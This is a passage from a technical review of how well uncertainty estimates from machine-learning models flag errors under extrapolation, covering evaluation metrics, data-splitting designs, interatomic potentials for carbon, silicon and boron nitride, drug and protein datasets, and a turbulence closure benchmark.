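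*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) advises against rank correlation because it is unstable on small test sets, and recommends a measure based on discarding cases instead. In a discard test, the researcher removes the most uncertain predictions step by step and checks whether the average error of the rest falls. In the engineer's example, the average absolute error is 1.4. If the error bars are widest for the ten unfamiliar cases, the researcher removes those first and the average falls to 1. If the error bars are all identical, there is no reason to remove one case before another. The test helps a user choose a cut-off, but it doesn't check whether the error bars are the right size. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) takes a falling error curve as a sign that storm forecasts are well calibrated, but the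 curve would be the same if every error bar shrank tenfold.

A researcher can also test how well the uncertainty flags a particular group of cases. The wine experiment measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random case from the group has a higher uncertainty than a random case from the rest. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) defines the group as predictions whose error exceeds a threshold. Other studies use unfamiliar inputs, which is a different test because a model may predict some unfamiliar cases well and some familiar ones badly.

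A detector with a high area under the ROC curve can still give mostly false alarms if unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 9 of them along with 10% of the other 990. It then flags 108 cases, of which only 9, or about 8%, are unfamiliar.

The table shows several measures for the engineer's 100 predictions with three sets of Gaussian error bars. The predictions are the same in every row.

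| Stated standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals, all cases | Coverage, unfamiliar cases | Negative log-likelihood | Continuous ranked probability score | Area under the curve for unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 for every case | 90% | 0% | 2.26 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 1 if familiar, 5 if unfamiliar | 100% | 100% | 1.58 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 if familiar, 0.5 if unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 48.8 | 1.32 | 1.0 |

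The first row has the best overall coverage because it is the only one that matches the stated 90%. The area under the curve does not distinguish the second row from the third, even though the third row's error bars are ten times too narrow. The second row does best on both proper scores, but the engineer couldn't tell from an average score where the other two rows go wrong. Similar conflicts occur with real methods. In *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction*, no method did well on all four measures.

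### What to withhold

A researcher who has no data from the new region can withhold part of the existing data from training and test the model on that part instead. How far the model has to extrapolate depends on which data the researcher withholds.

| Test design | What the researcher withholds | Why the result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random share of the cases | Close relatives of the test cases stay in the training data |
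| Cluster or chemical family | A group of similar cases, or all compounds of one element | Neighbouring groups may still cover the withheld one |
| Split by time | Everything after a certain date | Later years may repeat earlier conditions |
| Extremes | The highest or rarest values | Few cases remain for testing, and their inputs may be ordinary |
| Changed simulated climate | All simulations of a warmer world | The same simulator produced both climates, so they share its errors |

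A random split measures how well the model predicts more cases of the same kind, but it doesn't test extrapolation. A split by time is closer to how people use a forecast, but it tests a new regime only if conditions have changed between the training and test periods. Simulated climates allow much larger changes, such as the 4 K of ocean warming under which an early closure failed, and they provide the true answer for every grid cell.

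Testing a model only on extreme events can reward it for predicting them too often. If a researcher scores only the days when a heat record was broken, a model that predicts a record every day will look excellent. The researcher can avoid this by also scoring days with similar forecasts or starting conditions when no record was broken.

The choice of which data to withhold can affect the measured error more than the choice of model. In *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 graph networks, which treat a crystal as a set of linked atoms. They withheld clusters of similar crystals, crystals from sparse regions of the data, or crystals with rare property values. For the refractive index, the average error ranged from 0.22 when they withheld single materials with rare values to 1.57 for single materials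 with unusual structures.

No design was the hardest for every property. Grouping crystals by the arrangement of atoms around each atom gave the largest errors for five of the six datasets, but the second smallest for the refractive index. Tan and colleagues also chose the number of groups to make the error as large as possible for most of the datasets. This is reasonable for a stress test, but the resulting error doesn't estimate how the model would do on the next material a chemist tries.

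### Extrapolation tests that turned out to be interpolation

Many tests described as out-of-distribution are much easier than they sound. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) created more than 700 tasks from three databases of calculated crystal properties. In each task, they withheld every material with a certain feature, such as a chemical element or a type of symmetry, and trained models on the rest. They measured accuracy mainly by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average of the test set and negative for anything worse.

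In tests that each withheld one chemical element from the Materials Project training data, a graph network predicted formation energy with an *R*² above 0.95 in 85% of cases. A much simpler model built from decision trees reached that level in 68%. The graph network exceeded 0.95 in every test that withheld a symmetry group instead. These tests were easier because a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of a different symmetry class, so the training data still contained crystals nearly identical to the withheld ones.

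To find out which tasks required extrapolation, Li and colleagues compared materials by the features that a model uses internally. They compressed these features to two dimensions, estimated the density of training data around each test material and counted the material as outside the training region if the density was below a threshold. When they withheld magnesium compounds from training, 76% of them were still inside this region, but when they withheld oxygen compounds, 87% were outside it, and *R*² for the compounds outside was close to zero.

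The most informative test used materials with five or more elements and a model trained only on materials with fewer elements. An earlier study had described success on this test as an ability that emerges in large models. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the test materials lay inside the region covered by the training data, and that the error on them was lower than on an ordinary random test set.

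The results depend on how a model represents an element. The graph network and the tree models describe elements by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data lies between its neighbours in these properties. A language model that treated element symbols as separate words lacked this information. It did worst in most of the tests with a missing element, although its accuracy on random splits was good. The same test can therefore require interpolation from one model and extrapolation from another.

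The density method uses features learned by the model under test, so if the model gives an unfamiliar material similar features to a familiar one, the method would place it inside the training region. Density also followed error only on average. Li and colleagues found a second difference between the easy and hard tasks. More training data steadily reduced the error for materials inside the training region, but often not for those outside it. In the largest database, increasing a hydrogen-free training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the average error on hydrogen compounds five times larger.

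Inaccurate predictions can still be useful. The graph network consistently overestimated the formation energies of oxygen compounds that were not in its training data, which gave it a poor *R*², but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values. A chemist who only wants to rank candidates could still use them.

### Verification and validation

Engineers faced similar problems with conventional simulations and developed checks called verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, while validation compares the results with observations to check that the equations are the correct ones for the purpose. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) adapt these checks to learned models in 16 recommendations.

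They begin by asking modellers to state what the model is for, which outputs matter and under what conditions people will use it, including the geometry, the timescale and the external forces. The modeller should describe four sets of conditions separately. In their example, a learned model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland, these are:

- verification, on simple problems with known solutions;
- calibration, which adjusts the unknown friction under the ice until the model matches the measured surface speed;
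- validation, against the rate at which the line where the ice begins to float has moved over the past decade;
- application, which is a forecast of the glacier's mass in 2100.

With each step, the processes become more complex and the data scarcer. Calibration here changes an input to the trained network and leaves its weights unchanged. Validation requires independent observations and a standard of accuracy that suits the purpose, which makes it different from cross-validation, in which machine-learning researchers test a model on held-out parts of its own data.

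Verification is harder for neural networks than for conventional programs. An engineer can refine the grid of a simulation and check that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts, but most networks have no known rate. Jakeman and colleagues recommend retraining the network on different samples of data and from different random starts, and reporting how much the error varies. They also suggest generating data from a random network and checking whether training recovers its predictions. They consider the usual practice, a single score on held-out data, insufficient. Singh, Farrell-Maupin and Faghihi (2024), in *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models*, similarly object that the guarantees behind such scores assume more data than computationally intensive simulations usually supply. They make validation part of choosing a surrogate, adjusting the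 complexity of a Bayesian neural network until it meets criteria set in advance.

The distinction between verification and validation is especially useful for surrogates. The builder of a surrogate can verify it at almost any new point by running the slow simulation there, as was done to find the limits of the superconducting-magnet model. Agreement would show that the surrogate reproduces the simulation at that point, but it would not validate the simulation against nature.

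Jakeman and colleagues say that a model that has passed a validation test must still be accepted only if it is accurate enough in the conditions of use, where there are often no observations. The modeller therefore has to carry every known source of uncertainty forward into the forecast and compare the result with a limit agreed with the forecast's users. The error from a wrong model structure is the hardest to include. Jakeman and colleagues see some progress for hybrid models, which place a learned component inside trusted equations, but write that purely learned models still need significant research.

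### When nobody knows the true answer

Without true values in the new region, a researcher can still check whether the uncertainty rises there. Hinds and colleagues applied their networks to 253 spectra from Mars, where the composition of the rocks is generally unknown. The epistemic share of the variance rose most for the ensemble and less for variational inference, and it stayed negligible for the Laplace approximation. They had fixed the noise variance for each oxide, so a larger share could come only from more disagreement between the sampled networks. This check gives reason to doubt error bars that don't widen on Martian data, but even those that pass it may be far too narrow.

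A more detailed version of this check compares the uncertainty with distance from the training data. *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity* measures how different each chemical is from its five nearest neighbours in the training set. The average uncertainty rose with this distance. The check depends on how distance is defined, since two chemicals with similar structures can differ greatly in toxicity.

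Checking predictions against physical laws can reveal some errors without any reference measurement. The nine oxides in the Mars study should make up nearly all of a rock, so predicted amounts that add up to 80% or 120% must be wrong. A total near 100% is little evidence that the predictions are right, because errors in different oxides can cancel. A similar check showed that the ACE climate emulator did not conserve energy.

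A researcher can also test extrapolation on existing data by withholding the outermost 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and recording how quickly the errors and the error bars grow. If the errors grow faster than the error bars, the error bars are probably too narrow further out as well. This inference is itself an extrapolation, and it fails if a new process, such as melting, begins in the new region.

In the closure tests that Haußmann and colleagues describe (unrelated to turbulence closures), particle physicists choose a law to treat as the truth, generate many sets of artificial measurements from it with realistic noise, and repeat the whole fit on each set. Because they know the true law, they can compare the error bars with the actual errors everywhere, including where there are no measurements. The result holds only for the law they chose. A stricter test would use several plausible laws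 that agree where there are data and diverge elsewhere. Since these laws fit the data equally well, the error bars outside the data should be wide enough to include all their predictions.

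## Do error bars flag failures in atomic and molecular modelling?

Atomic modelling is a good place to test error bars because a chemist can compute a reference answer for almost any arrangement of atoms. The reference usually comes from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for solving the quantum mechanics of electrons. DFT is slow, but a few dozen calculations outside the training data are practical. In the tests of interatomic potentials below, "error" means the difference from DFT and excludes DFT's own error. Energies are in millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, and the thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV.

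### Squeezing and stretching carbon

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested potentials on arrangements of atoms that moved away from the training data in small steps, and checked how the error bars changed. Their dataset has 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, taken from diamond, graphite, and one- and two-layer graphene. (Graphene is a single honeycomb sheet of carbon atoms, and graphite is a stack of such sheets.) Most come from DFT simulations of the materials vibrating at 300 to 900 K. Some come from 1,500 K, and some are single sheets stretched or compressed by up to 3%. They trained on a random 90% of the data and tested on the rest.

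They built four ensembles of 100 networks each, all with three hidden layers of 128 tanh units:

- a bootstrap ensemble, with each network trained on a different random resample of the data;
- a dropout ensemble, made from one trained network by disabling a random 10% or so of its units each time;
- a random-initialization ensemble, with the same data but different starting weights;
- a snapshot ensemble, made by saving one network every 100 passes through the data, late in its training.

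The error bar was the standard deviation of the 100 predictions, with no later correction.

The four ensembles did about equally well on the held-out arrangements, which gave no good reason to prefer one method. Their root-mean-square energy errors were between 6.2 and 9.2 meV per atom, and the average error bar was generally about as large as the average error. The bootstrap error bars had the strongest correlation with the actual errors, but they were often too narrow, especially for forces. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect this is because successive snapshots of a vibrating crystal are nearly identical, so resampling them hardly changes the training set. For the other ensembles, the correlation between error bar and error was generally weak.

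The researchers then computed the energy of diamond, graphene and graphite as they changed the lattice spacing, the size of the crystal's repeating unit, by up to 10% in either direction. Compressing diamond by 10% along every axis reduces its volume by 27%. The true energy curve is close to a parabola near its lowest point, because squeezing or stretching the crystal raises its energy.

For graphene and graphite, the DFT values near the natural spacing lay inside the one-standard-deviation bands. Farther from that spacing, the predictions drifted away from DFT, and in many cases the bands did not widen enough to cover the difference. For diamond, most of the DFT values lay outside the bands. Correct Gaussian bands of this width would miss about a third of the values, but the shape of the diamond curve was also wrong. When the crystal was stretched, the predicted energy flattened out instead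 of rising, and the bands stayed narrow. The predicted vibration frequencies of diamond were also far from DFT, and the bands missed the DFT values even though they were wide.

This failure occurred even though diamond makes up 843 of the 4,788 arrangements. When Kurniawan and colleagues plotted the atoms' surroundings along the two directions in which the training data vary most, the diamond energy curve hardly overlapped the training data. Strongly compressed graphene and graphite also lay outside. A training set can therefore include a material but not the particular states that a user wants to simulate.

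The most worrying result came at the ends of the curves. As the inputs moved outside the training data, the networks' spread at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or even shrank while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three materials, although in graphene and graphite it appeared only when the spacing changed by 20%. A user who saw only the error bar could mistake an extreme compression for a milder one, or even for a structure like those in the training data.

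### Why did the spread shrink?

The evidence is mixed on whether saturation of the tanh activation explains the low spread. Kurniawan and colleagues examined the outputs of the last hidden layer for graphene. At a spacing of 2.0 Å, far into compression, the outputs were bunched at the two extremes of tanh and the spread was low. At 2.3 Å, the outputs were more dispersed and the spread was high. Both results fit the saturation explanation, but the outputs were also bunched at the extremes near graphene's natural spacing, which is inside the training data.

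Saturation is therefore normal for these networks and not a sign of extrapolation. It is also a better explanation for a spread that stops growing than for one that shrinks. The researchers consider it at most a partial explanation and suggest trying other activation functions.

They also repeated the test with SchNet, a graph network that learns its own description of each atom's surroundings. Trained on the same carbon data to a similar held-out error, SchNet was also overconfident outside that data, and in some cases its uncertainty levelled off. One more architecture doesn't establish a general rule, but it makes the result less likely to be specific to one design.

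A user can try to widen a dropout ensemble's error bars by raising the dropout rate, because disabling more units makes the predictions differ more. For stretched diamond, rates above 10% did widen the bands, and the predicted energy began to rise as it should, though Kurniawan and colleagues consider this better accuracy incidental. Under compression, the error and the uncertainty barely changed. At a rate of 80%, the network could no longer learn the energy curve and predicted an almost flat line. Choosing the rate that gives the right width also requires knowing the errors in the new region, which the error bars were supposed to estimate.

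### Silicon: networks that make the same mistake

Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a poor match between spread and error with a more advanced type of network, in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*. They trained 30 equivariant networks on liquid silicon at 2,000 K and five densities. An equivariant network has the symmetries of space built in, so rotating the atoms rotates the predicted forces with them. They chose a liquid because its atoms pass through a great variety of arrangements, so the training data might also cover the surroundings found in solids.

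In liquid silicon between 1,600 and 2,600 K, the size of the force errors hardly depended on temperature. Across eight crystal structures, the error was almost always larger than the stated uncertainty, by a factor of up to about five. For three of the structures, including ordinary diamond-type silicon, the uncertainty varied widely with volume while the error stayed large and nearly constant. For a crystal with one atom missing, the uncertainty changed by more than a factor of two as the surrounding atoms relaxed, while the error in the defect's energy stayed at about 1 electronvolt.

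The simplest fix, multiplying every error bar by a constant, therefore won't work. A factor that is right for a crystal at one volume would be wrong at another. A factor large enough for every structure tested might still be too small for the next one, and it would make the error bars on accurate predictions too wide to be useful.

Lu and colleagues also found that the errors of networks with different weights had an average correlation of 0.85 on the same held-out liquid arrangements. This helps to explain the overconfidence. Suppose the errors of all 30 networks average zero and have the same typical size, with that correlation between any two. The shared part then makes up 85% of each error's variance, and averaging can't remove it. Only the remaining 15% shows up as disagreement, so the error of the ensemble's average is about √(0.855/0.15), or 2.4, times the spread. Training on different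 subsets of the liquid data did not help, since the correlation was then 0.88. Some newer potentials widen the error bar to allow for such shared error.

The spread also grew with the size of the ensemble, up to about 30 members, where it was 2 to 2.5 times as large as with four. Many users train only four or five networks, so part of the overconfidence may come from using too few. But a small ensemble reduces the spread by a roughly constant factor, and the spread still did not match the error with all 30 networks.

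The potential was still useful despite its large errors. Its energies for the crystals were too high by roughly 115 meV per atom, but much of this offset cancels when a chemist subtracts one crystal's energy from another's. It predicted that silicon changes from the diamond structure to a denser one at 12.0 ± 3.1 gigapascals, and the DFT value of 10.4 falls within that error bar. Error bars were less helpful on the finer question of which form of silicon is most stable, where the potential wrongly predicted a hexagonal variant of diamond.

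### Bayesian networks against ensembles

All of these error bars came from ensembles or dropout. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks with a distribution over their weights do better. It compares five-member ensembles with two Bayesian neural networks trained by variational inference. One treats the weights as independent Gaussians. The other, called a radial network, links the weights by drawing them all with a shared random length. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 15 units.

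The first dataset has 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide and the second has 7,165 small organic molecules. The researchers also trained models on a fifth of the titanium dioxide data, with the same test set. The table gives the mean absolute energy error and the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error.

| Training data | Measure | Deep ensemble | BNN with independent weights | Radial BNN |
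|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all | Error (meV per atom) | 6 | 21 | 21 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Titanium dioxide, one fifth | Error (meV per atom) | 35 | 54 | 77 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Organic molecules | Error (meV per atom) | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The ensemble was more accurate on titanium dioxide and ranked its errors better in two of the three cases. Its rank correlations look low, but even exactly correct error bars would reach only about 0.3 to 0.55 in the simulations of Rasmussen and colleagues. Farris and colleagues did not run that simulation for their own models, so it is unclear how much the correlations could improve. They did find that between 42% and 55% of the ensemble's most uncertain quarter of predictions were also in the quarter with the largest errors, compared with the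 25% expected by chance.

The radial network shows that good average calibration can hide very bad predictions. With a fifth of the data, it had the lowest calibration error of the three, 0.05 against 0.20 for the ensemble, and its overall coverage was about right. But its average negative log-likelihood was 58, against −3.3 for the ensemble, because its worst predictions were very far off and had small error bars.

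Training on all the titanium dioxide data took 1.3 hours for the ensemble's five networks together and about an hour for each BNN. The ensemble made predictions about 20 times faster, since it needed only five runs while each BNN needed 20 draws of its weights.

This comparison favours ensembles for potentials of this kind, but it provides little evidence about extrapolation because the test structures were always a random share of the same dataset. Removing four fifths of the training data leaves larger gaps between familiar structures, but it does not test predictions for a new phase or an extreme pressure.

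### Recognising a solid after training on a liquid

The most favourable result comes from Willow, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*. They trained an equivariant potential only on liquid boron nitride (48,000 arrangements), then tested it on 6,000 liquid and 5,000 solid arrangements. Their loss function fits an uncertainty for the forces as well as the energy, which made the ensemble much more accurate than one trained with an energy uncertainty alone.

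The comparison covers five ways of estimating uncertainty. The third column of the table shows the area under the curve for telling solids from liquids, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Area under the curve | Growth in energy error from liquid to solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Predicts its own noise variance | 0.54 | 37-fold |
| SWAG | Fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training | 0.58 | 36-fold |
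| Last-layer method | Treats the final layer as uncertain, after training | 0.71 | 13-fold |
| IVON | Variational inference that uses the curvature of the loss | 1.00 | 11-fold |
| Deep ensemble | Ten networks, each with its own noise variance | 1.00 | 50-fold |

Two methods separated solids from liquids perfectly. The single network did little better than guessing, as expected of a model that estimates only noise. SWAG was almost as poor even though it is a Bayesian approximation, so using a Bayesian method does not ensure good separation. Nor did more accurate predictions. IVON's energy errors on the liquid were about seven times those of the ensemble, but it recognised every solid. The last-layer method had the smallest error on solids but missed many of them.

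The perfect scores call for caution for two reasons. A liquid and a crystal are very different, so the test has no borderline cases, such as a crystal compressed by 4%. Willow and colleagues also tuned their models with a combined score that included the detection of unfamiliar structures, which may have helped the methods that responded to such tuning.

### Detecting the unfamiliar and predicting the error

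The tests measure different things, which mostly explains how two methods can recognise every solid when ensembles did so badly on carbon and silicon. To score 1.00, a method only has to give every solid a higher uncertainty than every liquid. If all the liquid uncertainties were below 2 meV and all the solid ones were exactly 3 meV, the score would be perfect whether the solid predictions were off by 3 meV or by 300 meV.

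The boron nitride ensemble's uncertainties rose with its errors, and a scatter plot of the two looked reasonable in both phases. But every method had trouble with calibration on the energies of solids, although the ensemble did better than the rest. The last-layer method had a calibration error of 0.33 on these energies. If that figure is the average squared gap between stated and observed coverage, the usual definition, a model gets 0.33 when its intervals miss the truth at every level of confidence. For forces, by contrast, the error bars were too wide in both phases.

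For silicon, the uncertainties correctly flagged unfamiliar solids but were a poor guide to the size of the error. Lu and colleagues point out that distrusting any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds the largest one seen on liquid test data, about 2 meV per atom, would mean retraining for every solid they tried. Two of those solids, a cubic and a hexagonal close-packed crystal, had similar uncertainties of around 2 meV per atom. The energy curve was quite accurate for the cubic crystal but much worse for the hexagonal one, so a chemist could not have told from the uncertainties which prediction to keep. The potential even put the two crystals in the wrong order of stability.

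A second problem is that, in carbon under extreme compression, uncertainty rises with distance from the training data and then falls. A detector with a fixed threshold works as long as uncertainty keeps rising or stays high. If uncertainty falls again, the detector may flag cases at the edge of the data but miss those further out. A test that compares one group of familiar cases with one group of unfamiliar ones can't reveal this failure. Detecting it requires measuring uncertainty at increasing distances from the data.

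### Choosing the next calculation

Error bars that flag likely errors without giving their size may be enough for deciding which DFT calculation to run next. Willow and colleagues tested this on a flexible drug-like molecule. They started with an ensemble of networks trained on 500 arrangements at 300 K, then added between 10 and 200 arrangements from hotter simulations. They chose the additions at random, by distance in a simple geometric description, by highest predicted variance, or by a measure of disagreement between the networks. This last measure is the epistemic part of the entropy formula, which for Gaussian predictions is half the difference between the logarithm of the total variance and the average logarithm of the individual variances.

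The table gives the force error at 1,200 K, in meV per ångström. Before any additions it was 120.8.

| Arrangements added | Random | Farthest away | Highest variance | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102.4 | 108.6 | 97.1 | 85.2 |
| 20 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 74.4 | 78.3 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| 100 | 55.6 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| 200 | 45.6 | 59.9 | 42.7 | 41.3 |

Choosing by either uncertainty measure beat random choice at every size, while choosing the most distant arrangements did worse than random choice. So the ensemble's uncertainty contained useful information that this measure of distance did not. The case for separating out the epistemic part is weaker, because doing so clearly helped with 10 additions, hurt with 20, and made little difference after that. On the easier test at 600 K, random choice had caught up by 200 additions.

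This real benefit depends on DFT being available to correct the model after each alarm. The process can also tolerate mistakes because a false alarm wastes only one calculation, whereas a missed failure in a finished simulation may end up in a paper.

### A benchmark of materials properties

Potentials predict energies and forces for moving atoms, but many chemists want to predict a single property, such as stiffness, for thousands of candidate crystals. Tan and colleagues, whose rules for withholding crystals varied widely in difficulty, also tested uncertainty estimates. They ran 12 graph networks, published between 2018 and 2025, on 1,375 tasks built from six datasets and six withholding rules. For the largest dataset, on band gaps, they used only the two rules that cluster crystals by structure, to limit computation.

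Every network had an evidential output layer with dropout before it. This gave three uncertainty measures: the evidential one, the spread across 50 dropout runs, and a combination that averages the evidential outputs over those runs. The table gives their rank correlation with the actual error, averaged over the networks.

| Property | Crystals in dataset | Evidential | Dropout spread | Combined |
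|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 4,764 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Shear modulus (stiffness) | 10,987 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 18,928 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Band gap | 106,113 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Energy to peel off a layer | 636 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Superconducting temperature | 1,016 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The combined measure was best or tied for best on four properties, but a chemist could not have known in advance which measure to use for the refractive index or for layered materials. More data did not produce better warnings either, since the largest dataset gave only a middling correlation. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 may not be far from what well-calibrated error bars would give, for the reason that applied to titanium dioxide. Correlations near zero, such as the one between dropout spread and error on stiffness, are harder to justify.

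The uncertainties were more erratic in size than in ranking. On the hardest refractive-index test, the 12 networks had similar average errors, between 1.51 and 1.67, but their average evidential variances ranged from 0.9 to 330,000. Tan and colleagues generally treat lower uncertainty as better, which is hard to defend because a lower value is an improvement only if it is closer to the actual error.

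They also report that training with dropout and the evidential loss cut prediction errors by 70.6%. Most of the error values for ordinary training were taken from an earlier publication, so other differences in training may explain some of the reduction. The 70.6% figure also averages errors for three properties with different units. For these reasons, it is not good evidence that modelling uncertainty makes extrapolation more accurate.

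### Medicines over time

Withholding a cluster of crystals creates an artificial shift, but drug companies face a natural one because the molecules they make change over the years. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, used data from 15 of AstraZeneca's laboratory tests, each covering between 5,082 and 92,161 compounds. They divided each test's history into five periods. In the main comparison, they trained models on the first three periods, tuned them on the fourth and tested them on the fifth.

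Seven of the tests measure activity against a biological target. The other eight measure general properties that matter to every project, such as solubility and toxicity to the heart. The data shifted much more in the target-based tests. In that work, chemists move from one family of similar molecules to another, so both the structures and the share of successful compounds change from period to period.

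The models predict the probability that a compound has the desired property. This probability already expresses uncertainty if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the compounds given an 80% chance have the property. Friesacher and colleagues compared a plain network with an ensemble of 25 networks, dropout averaged over 400 runs, a BNN trained by Bayes by Backprop, and a random forest.

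For the general properties, the ensemble or the BNN had the best-calibrated probabilities in seven of the eight tests. This advantage mostly disappeared in the target-based tests. The ensemble was still among the best nearly every time, but the plain network matched its calibration in five of the seven. The BNN became erratic at telling active from inactive compounds. It was the best in one target-based test, but in another it scored a random active compound above a random inactive one only 29% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

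The extra methods thus helped least where the data had shifted most. Dataset size complicates this comparison, since most of the target-based tests are smaller, and two of the smallest also had large shifts. But three of the general tests, on liver enzymes that break down drugs, have only 13,000 to 14,000 compounds, about as many as the larger target-based ones. The BNN ranked compounds best on two of those three, so small datasets alone are unlikely to explain its failures.

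### Proteins with more mutations

Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, tested seven uncertainty methods on eight tasks from three collections of proteins. Protein engineers change some of the building blocks in a protein's sequence and measure how well the result works. Variants with one or two changes are easy to measure, and it is useful to predict how variants with many changes will perform. The tasks therefore differ in how far the test data are from the training data, ranging from random splits to one that trains on variants with a single mutation and tests on the rest. Five of the methods are based on convolutional networks, and the other two are a Gaussian process and a Bayesian linear regression.

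As the shift grew, prediction errors rose substantially, while the usual measure of miscalibration rose only slightly. That measure alone would not show how poorly the error bars ranked predictions by error. On the hardest tasks, the correlation between uncertainty and error was near zero for most methods. A single network that predicts its own noise and an evidential network ranked errors best under small and moderate shifts, but the single network did poorly under large ones.

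No method was best overall. Among the convolutional networks, the ensemble was often one of the most accurate but also one of the worst calibrated. The Gaussian process and linear regression were often better calibrated than the networks.

Greenman and colleagues then used the uncertainties to choose protein sequences. When the aim was to improve the model, choosing uncertain sequences sometimes beat choosing at random, mostly in later rounds. It did worse in some early rounds, perhaps because the model had not yet learned enough for its uncertainty estimates to be useful. Better calibration scores were not associated with larger gains. When the aim was to find the best proteins, search rules that add uncertainty to the prediction never beat picking the sequences with the highest predictions. The researchers suggest that these searches may be easy enough to need no exploration. The searches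 also used the random splits, so the result does not show how uncertainty would perform in a search far from the starting data.

### What use is such an error bar?

The evidence supports using disagreement between networks as a warning near the edge of the training data and as a way to choose the next calculation. A deep ensemble is a sensible default. It ranked errors better than variational BNNs in most of the comparisons on potentials, and it was one of the two methods that recognised every boron nitride solid. The carbon and silicon results are strong evidence against using this disagreement to estimate the size of the error in a new phase or at an extreme pressure. They come from two elements and a few network designs, so they don't show how often such failures occur. But one clear case of an error bar shrinking as the error grows is enough to show that a small error bar needs an independent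 check.

That opinion could come from an extrapolation grade, which compares a new structure with the training set instead of comparing networks with each other. It could also come from repeating the carbon test on the material at hand. Before simulating a crystal under pressure, a chemist can compute its DFT energy at ten or twenty spacings, extending somewhat beyond the simulation's range, and plot the error and the error bar side by side. For a simple crystal, this takes little computation compared with the thousands of calculations in the training set. The test won't cover defects and surfaces, where silicon's errors were largest, so those need their own reference calculations.

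## Do error bars flag failures in fluid dynamics and differential equations?

Reference answers are scarcer in fluid dynamics than in chemistry, because a simulation that resolves every eddy needs far more computation than the engineering simulation it would check. Researchers therefore test error bars on closure formulas, on equations that are easy to solve, or on a small collection of detailed simulations. In these tests, epistemic uncertainty usually rises on unfamiliar inputs, but by less than the error.

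### A turbulence closure whose formula is known

Many engineering simulations solve only for the average flow, so they need a closure for the Reynolds stresses, which represent the momentum that turbulent fluctuations carry. Grogan and colleagues trained their models to reproduce an existing closure formula, so they could compute the error at any input. The formula takes two inputs, the strengths of the flow's deformation and rotation, and returns three coefficients, all between −1 and 1, that determine the stresses. The data contain no noise.

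The formula uses cube roots where *D*, a combination of the inputs, is positive, and a cosine where *D* is negative. The researchers trained each method on all inputs, then only on those with *D* ≥ 0, then only on those with *D* ≤ 0. The test grid of 490,000 points always included both positive and negative *D*. The table gives the root-mean-square error and, for the two restricted training sets, the miscalibration area, which ranges from 0 (ideal) to 0.5 (worst).

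| Method | Error, trained on all inputs | Error, trained on *D* ≥ 0 | Error, trained on *D* ≤ 0 | Miscalibration area, *D* ≥ 0 | Miscalibration area, *D* ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 0.00046 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.00085 | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Variational inference | 0.00088 | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.00002 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
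| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.0017 | 0.021 | 0.059 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Training on one regime instead of all the data made the ensemble's error 80 to 90 times larger. The exact Gaussian process's error was about a twentieth of the ensemble's with all the data, but half to two thirds of the ensemble's after training on one regime. These errors are averages over the whole grid, including the regime the models had learned, so the errors in the new regime were larger.

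The variational network was the most accurate of the three network methods in one case and the least accurate in the other. Grogan and colleagues attribute its good result to lucky starting weights, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

Dropout's error bars were so narrow that they were almost useless. Its negative log-likelihood was 1.2 billion after training on *D* ≥ 0, while the ensemble's was −5.9 million. If the total covers three outputs at every test point, dropout averaged about 800 per output, equivalent to an error of 40 standard deviations. Narrow error bars are to be expected at a dropout rate of 0.1%, because the repeated runs are nearly identical.

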